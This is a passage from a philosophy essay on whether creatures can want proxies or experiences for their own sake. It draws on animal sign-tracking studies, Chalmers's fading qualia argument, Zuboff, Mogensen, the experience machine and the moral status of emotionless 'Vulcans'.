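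Shelly Flagel and colleagues (2011) studied two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in an unfamiliar place and the other for low activity. The more active rats became sign-trackers and the less active ones became goal-trackers. Both groups learned that the lever meant food, since both responded reliably when it appeared. As training went on, dopamine in part of the sign-trackers' reward system responded more to the lever and less to the pellet, but the goal-trackers showed no such shift. The researchers also gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug during training and later tested them without it. The goal-trackers had learned normally, but the sign-trackers had not.

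The goal-trackers' behavior is awkward for Pober's theory that to desire food is to predict, through the dopamine system, that it will be rewarding. They predicted food and went to the right place, yet the dopamine signal did not move to the lever. Either they didn't desire the food, which is hard to believe, or part of the predicting happens outside the dopamine system. Pober could accept the second explanation, since he doesn't tie the theory to a particular chemical.

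Sign-tracking comes closer than a habit to wanting the means for itself, although the lever is strictly a proxy, since it does nothing to produce the food. A habit is a tendency to make a certain movement, while the sign-tracker's behaviour is directed at an object. Terry Robinson and Flagel had shown in 2009 that sign-trackers would also learn something new to get the lever. When poking their noses into a hole made the lever appear briefly, without any food, they poked more than the goal-trackers did. By Stalnaker's standard, learning a new way to get something is good evidence of a desire for it.

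The lever might still attract the rat only because of the food, so experimenters have tested this by devaluing the food, as Adams did. Sara Morrison and colleagues reported in 2015 that goal-trackers then went to the tray less, while sign-trackers approached the lever as much as before, as we would expect if the lever had become attractive independently of the food. But other laboratories have found that devaluation does reduce sign-tracking, and in the salt-lever experiment the rats' feelings about a lever reversed as soon as their bodies needed the salt it signalled. So the lever can stay attractive after the food loses its appeal, but it doesn't always.

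David and Harriet Williams showed in 1969 that pigeons would peck a lit disc that signalled grain even though every peck cancelled the grain. This resembles Offer D, in that the pigeons took the proxy and lost the goal, but they may not have understood the offer. Pecking is how pigeons normally get grain, and they may never have learned that it cancelled the grain here.

In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a raccoon that behaved even more like Mill's miser. They taught it to drop coins into a box in exchange for food. It managed with one coin, though it was slow to let go. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again, and got worse at the task even though it was missing meals. The Brelands noted that raccoons rub and wash their prey in much the same way, so it may have been treating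 the coins as food. A miser, by contrast, knows he can't eat his coins and keeps them even when he doesn't expect to spend them. The Brelands could have tested whether the raccoon wanted the coins for themselves by offering it a crayfish and watching whether it let go of the coins.

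## Can someone want an experience for what it is, not for what it does?

A person who loves salty food would get little from a strip of paper that turned blue in salty soup. The strip might detect salt as well as her tongue does, but she wants the taste. So people do want an experience itself, not only the information it carries.

A desire for a taste itself, rather than for what it does, is harder for a functionalist to describe than a desire for a kidney. We can point to a kidney without saying what it does. But a taste is a state of mind, and functionalists hold that what a state of mind does makes it the state it is. Someone who wants the taste itself seems to want something that a description of its causes and effects leaves out.

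### The engine and the cold hand

*Gasoline Gal*, the story of the buyer who refused a fuel-cell car, turns out to be about this problem. Its author, torekp, in *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)*, compares the car's engine to a feeling of cold. (None of the three posts mentions kidneys or salt, but the comparison has the same form.)

In a thought experiment, Carol holds her left hand in hot water and her right hand in ice water for a few minutes, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket. The water feels chilly to her left hand and hot to her right, and she guesses its temperature badly. She then practises with a thermometer until she can judge the temperature with either hand. When the water is at 20 °C, she says that it feels like 20 to both. But her hands still feel very different to her, and she has only learned to judge the temperature despite the difference. torekp expects from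 similar studies of learning that a real person would get quite good at the task.

A car passes a road test if it accelerates and handles well, and Carol passes her test if she names the right temperature. Combustion is one way to pass the road test, and the chilly feeling is one way to pass Carol's. Each contributes to the result even though something else could replace it. A fuel cell could replace the car's engine, but if a mechanic took out the engine and put nothing in its place, the car would not move.

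Carol needn't value the two feelings equally just because they give her the same information. She might also object to having them replaced with sensations unlike any she had known, even if the new ones were just as informative. According to torekp, she could reasonably object more if the change affected all her senses, and more still if it affected how her desires and emotions felt.

One reader described hearing that people can learn to echolocate, or find objects by listening to echoes, and taking up the skill to discover what it felt like. The reader could have answered the same questions about the surroundings with a computer, pen and paper, but that seemed boring. The reader wanted the experience before ever having had it, at least partly out of curiosity.

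In *The language of desire (post 2 of 3)*, torekp (2015) argues that a desire's history determines its object. For example, Allie falls in love with a secret admirer who leaves her gifts and letters. She doesn't know he is Bob, but her desire is for Bob because he caused it. Similarly, "pain" and "elation" refer to the processes in humans that drive the behaviour we associate with those words. A desire can also keep its object after the original reward stops. Children whom adults praised for sharing may still want to share after the praise ends.

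This explains how Carol could want a process she can't describe, but not which process she wants. Every chilly feeling she has had was both activity in certain nerves and a state with certain causes and effects, so both were present whenever she learned to like or dislike the feeling. The evolutionary history of rats leaves the same uncertainty about whether they want sodium or its taste.

### Two replies and their costs

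A functionalist can reply that the chilly feeling is itself a functional role, but a more detailed one than detecting that water is at 20 °C. Whatever plays this role also makes Carol want to warm her hand, reminds her of swimming in winter and leads her to say that the water feels cold. A thermometer has none of these effects. On this view, an implant that had all of them would preserve the feeling, so someone who wanted only the feeling would have no reason to refuse it.

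In the comments, torekp leans towards a similar view, that what matters is how a mind processes information, meaning "algorithms, not just functions". Different algorithms, or series of steps, can give the same answer. One person may find 5 × 7 by adding 7 five times, and another may remember it from school. Gal, too, cares about the process in her engine and doesn't mind which metal it is made of.

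It is hard to say how detailed the role must be. If a rough match is enough, a sophisticated thermometer might count as feeling cold. If every detail matters, Carol loses the feeling when she forgets her winter swims, and a silicon Martian could hardly ever feel what a human feels. Counting only the details that affect how the water feels would be circular, because the role was supposed to explain how it feels.

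Some philosophers also doubt that any amount of detail is enough. Pruss (2020), in *What if my kidney got smart*, imagines a kidney that computes the way his brain does, and he sees no guarantee that he would think with it.

The functionalist can instead say that Carol wants the realiser, the activity of her own nerves, much as a patient might want her own kidneys. Functionalism allows this, but it has an odd consequence. If a surgeon replaced those nerves with perfect substitutes while she slept, she would lose what she wanted and could never tell from how things felt.

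It may also misdescribe her reason, since Carol need not know anything about nerves to want the feeling. A realiser functionalist can answer that the feeling *is* the nerve activity, so wanting one is wanting the other, just as someone who wants water wants H₂O without knowing any chemistry. But after the operation, the implant fills the role in her that the nerve activity used to fill. We would still have to decide whether she had wanted that activity in particular or whatever made her feel cold.

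| What Carol wants | With only a thermometer | With an implant that fills the same detailed role |
|---|---|---|
| To know the temperature | gets it | gets it |
| The feeling, if feelings are detailed roles | loses it | keeps it |
| The activity of her own nerves | loses it | loses it |

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that such an implant would leave experience unchanged. *Qualia* is the philosophers' word for how experiences feel. A system's *functional organisation* consists of a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. A brain and a set of silicon chips could in principle have the same organisation.

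Chalmers begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show:

1. Suppose that Robot is a silicon copy of him with exactly the same organisation, but feels nothing.
2. Between him and Robot lies a series of possible brains, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. All of them behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
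4. If it disappears suddenly, a single chip can switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that.
5. If it disappears gradually, someone in the middle, Joe, has faded experiences. At a basketball game he praises the bright red uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge.
6. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. This is so implausible that we should reject the assumption and conclude that Robot has experiences too.

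Chalmers says that fading is implausible, not that it is contradictory.

In the philosopher John Searle's earlier version of the story, the patient hears himself calmly report a red object while he desperately wants to cry out that he is going blind. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be that desire, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and there is no reason to think that the chips have started to support a panic of their own. Functionalism about desire also predicts that the patient would lack this desire. Someone could accept functionalism about desire and still think that the patient's experience had faded.

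A desire can go unsatisfied without the person noticing, so even if the patient's judgements and desires all stay the same, that doesn't show that she still has what she wanted. A reader of *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)* imagined that Gal wants a faithful husband, and that he is unfaithful but hides it so well that it never affects her. The reader thought most people would find her preference reasonable, though another replied that undetected infidelity wouldn't matter to them. If Gal wants fidelity itself, she hasn't got what she wanted, however content she feels. Joe would be in the same position if he wanted to see bright red and his experience really had faded.

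But Joe's experience is his own, unlike a husband's infidelity in another town. Chalmers therefore relies on the principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in her experience. He supports it with a second thought experiment. If silicon made red things look blue, two brains in the series would have to have noticeably different experiences while differing in no more than a tenth of their parts. A surgeon could then install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each time someone flipped the switch, the apple on the patient's desk would go from looking red to looking blue, or the reverse, but she wouldn't notice because her organisation would stay the same.

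Chalmers adds that if this were possible, it might already be happening to everyone, since the molecules in our brains change all the time while their functions stay the same. This is awkward for the view that Carol wants the activity of her nerves, because if the exact material matters to her, she may be losing what she wants every day.

However, he presents the link between organisation and experience as a law of nature, and leaves open whether experience is something more than organisation. If it is, Carol could want the feeling without caring about the role that comes with it. But no offer could reveal this, because by that law nobody could give her the exact role without the feeling.

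### Half a visual field

Arnold Zuboff makes a stronger claim, that the feeling and the role can't be separated even in principle. His story in *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* begins when doctors revive him after years in a freezer. They seem to tell him that they will replace his left visual cortex, which handles the right side of his vision, with a gadget that sends the same signals to the rest of his brain. He protests that his vision is perfect, and they explain that they have already made the replacement.

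Zuboff concludes that the patient's experience on the right side of his vision must be the same as before. If it had changed and he complained, the gadget would not be a perfect replacement. If he didn't complain, he would have to speak and act normally with half his vision spoiled. Zuboff thinks this makes no sense, because someone in that state would bump into things and beg the doctors for help.

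Zuboff's argument in *What Is a Mind?* also applies to pain. If you were disposed in every way to treat a pain in your right hand as a tickle on the sole of your left foot, you would giggle, pull your foot away and remember it afterwards as a tickle. If it makes no sense to call this a pain in the hand, then what a feeling is depends on what it does, and no one could want a feeling for what it is apart from what it does.

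But the story about vision assumes part of what it tries to prove. Zuboff would not bump into things, because the gadget guarantees that his legs receive the right signals whatever he experiences. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living nerves can say that the experience used to guide him and that the gadget guides him now. Zuboff objects that the special chemistry of the nerves could never have affected what he said, since only their signals reach the parts of the brain that control speech. But in torekp's engine example, combustion turned the wheels of the old car, even though a fuel cell could have turned them in the same way. Likewise, an experience that depends on nerves could have caused what people say about it, even if a gadget could have caused the same words.

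### Could she fail to notice?

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the principle that we would notice the change. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same. Chalmers predicts that if surgeons installed the switch in him, he would report an unbroken red and become more convinced than ever. But he would give the same report even if his experience were changing, so the report couldn't settle whether it was.

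Chalmers considers blind patients who insist that they can see, but sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Ned Block finds this unfair. If Joe's introspection gets almost everything wrong, it is natural to say that it has broken down. Calling it healthy because its organisation is normal assumes that only organisation matters.

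Mogensen's own objection is harder to answer, because it doesn't require Joe to be wrong about anything. Suppose that seeing the game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only *brain* activity counts, just as only H₂O counts as water. As the surgeon swaps neurons for chips, the pattern never turns into a different one, so Joe never sees pink. Instead, it gradually becomes less clear whether the thing in his head is still a brain. Joe definitely sees bright red at first and definitely sees nothing by the end. In between, there is no fact about whether he sees bright red, but he definitely doesn't see anything else.

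This also avoids a sudden jump. Suppose we could reasonably set the cutoff for when a brain stops being a brain anywhere between 40% and 60% replacement. At 45%, three-quarters of the acceptable cutoffs have not been reached, so "Joe sees bright red" is, on some theories of vagueness, three-quarters true. At 55%, it is one-quarter true. No single neuron makes the difference on every acceptable cutoff.

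Midway through the operation, there would then be no fact about whether the patient still had the experience she wanted. That is strange, though perhaps no stranger than a pile of sand that is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. But the objection requires that consciousness can have vague boundaries, which many people find hard to believe of their own, and that experience depends on a pattern spread across the brain. Even if Mogensen is right about both, he has shown only how silicon could lack experience, not that it does.

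A perfect silicon neuron may also be impossible. Mogensen notes that Chalmers concludes only that something else would have the same experiences as a brain if it could have the same organisation. Dialysis machines do only part of a kidney's work, and a chip that passed on a neuron's electrical signals might similarly leave out something that mattered.

Because of these doubts, someone could refuse an implant even if she didn't want her neurons for their own sake. She may want the feeling and fear that the implant won't provide it, like the kidney patient who worried about the battery. If a philosopher convinced her that the feeling would stay and she still refused, that would be better evidence that she wanted the neurons themselves.

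### What the experience machine leaves out

People also want things that no experience can give them. If experience were all that anyone wanted, people should be happy to enter Nozick's experience machine.

Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else in particular. And we want contact with a reality that other people didn't design. He then imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever results a person's own efforts would have produced. He thought something would still be missing, because machines would be living our lives for us. This example separates wanting a result from wanting to achieve it oneself.

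Felipe De Brigard tested in 2010 whether people refuse the machine only because they prefer the life they have. He asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine by mistake and could go back to a real life they didn't remember. When he told them nothing about that life, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that in real life they were rich artists in Monaco, half chose to stay. When the real life was in a prison, 87% did.

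If people cared about reality above everything else, we would expect far fewer to have stayed, so attachment to a familiar life probably explains some of the refusals in the original story. But that attachment may be more than a bias. The students had to imagine leaving their friends and plans behind, and people can care about these even after learning that a machine produced them. A preference for the familiar also can't explain why about half were willing to leave for a life they knew nothing about, or why most people in Rowland's survey chose the real life for Boris, since both of his options were new to him.

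The tank and the wires also affect people's choices. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported that people were less willing to connect themselves to a machine than to take a pill with similar effects.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* offers a different explanation for the refusals: wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. The facial reactions that researchers use to measure liking don't always accompany wanting. The rats in the salt-lever experiment approached the lever before they had ever liked the strong salt it signalled, so an animal can want something that has never given it pleasure. But pleasure could still be what people want, because someone can badly want a pleasure she has never had. The refusals are better evidence that it isn't, once experimenters have controlled for the wires and the familiar life as reasons to refuse.

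People can also want both a real thing and the experience of it. *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. His moral intuition seems to require both something real and somebody's experience of it for full value. Someone with a desire like this would turn down a friendship that existed only in a machine, and also a real friendship that she could never feel. An experimenter who offered her only the friendship in the machine might wrongly conclude that she didn't care about the feeling.

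### Do desires matter without pleasure or pain?

If people want more than experience, perhaps it can be good for someone to get what she wants even if it never feels good. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers tests a related idea with Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans consciously see, hear and think, but they feel no pleasure or displeasure. One of them might spend her life trying to prove a theorem. By Stalnaker's standard she wants to prove it, but the pleasure-based theory implies that she doesn't.

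Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan, a being that can't enjoy anything or suffer, for a trivial convenience. If he is right, a being can matter morally for its own sake without either capacity.

The difficulty is explaining why a Vulcan matters and a *zombie* doesn't. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions just as a person does but has no experiences. Most people who think consciousness is necessary for moral status would say that nothing is good or bad for a zombie. Yet a zombie can work on the theorem as persistently as the Vulcan, so achieving a goal can't be enough to make a life go well. The Vulcan does have experiences, but they are all neutral. It is hard to see why experiencing the colour of her notepaper, for example, should make it matter whether she finishes her proof. If her neutral experiences don't make it matter, we have as much reason to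 deny moral status to Vulcans as to zombies.

A defender of Vulcans can say that a Vulcan consciously understands her goal and cares about it in her own way, while a zombie only behaves as if it did. This difference is real, but the defender still has to explain why it matters, because we can consciously understand many possible outcomes without their being good for us. Someone could instead reply that zombies are impossible, and Chalmers's argument suggests that nature doesn't allow them. But a simpler creature might still act on beliefs and goals without feeling anything, and we would have to decide whether its goals counted.

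Other philosophers would question whether Vulcans make sense. They hold that being pleased about something is just wanting it and believing that you have it. On that view, a Vulcan who wants to prove a theorem and believes she has done so is pleased, whether or not she feels satisfaction, so a being with desires stops being a Vulcan once she believes she has something she wants. But if pleasure doesn't need a feeling, an unconscious creature could apparently be pleased too, and it becomes less clear why pleasure should matter.

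Suppose a Vulcan wants to keep her own kidneys, and a surgeon secretly replaces them with a device that works just as well. She will never find out, and it wouldn't upset her if she did. Anyone who thinks nothing bad has happened to her must explain why Gal's undetected betrayal is bad for Gal, who feels nothing from it either. One possible answer is that thwarted desires matter only for beings who can feel pleasure or pain, but matter for them even when they never feel the loss. This fits both judgements, but it implies that the surgeon's deception would become bad for the Vulcan if she became able to feel toothache and nothing else about her changed.
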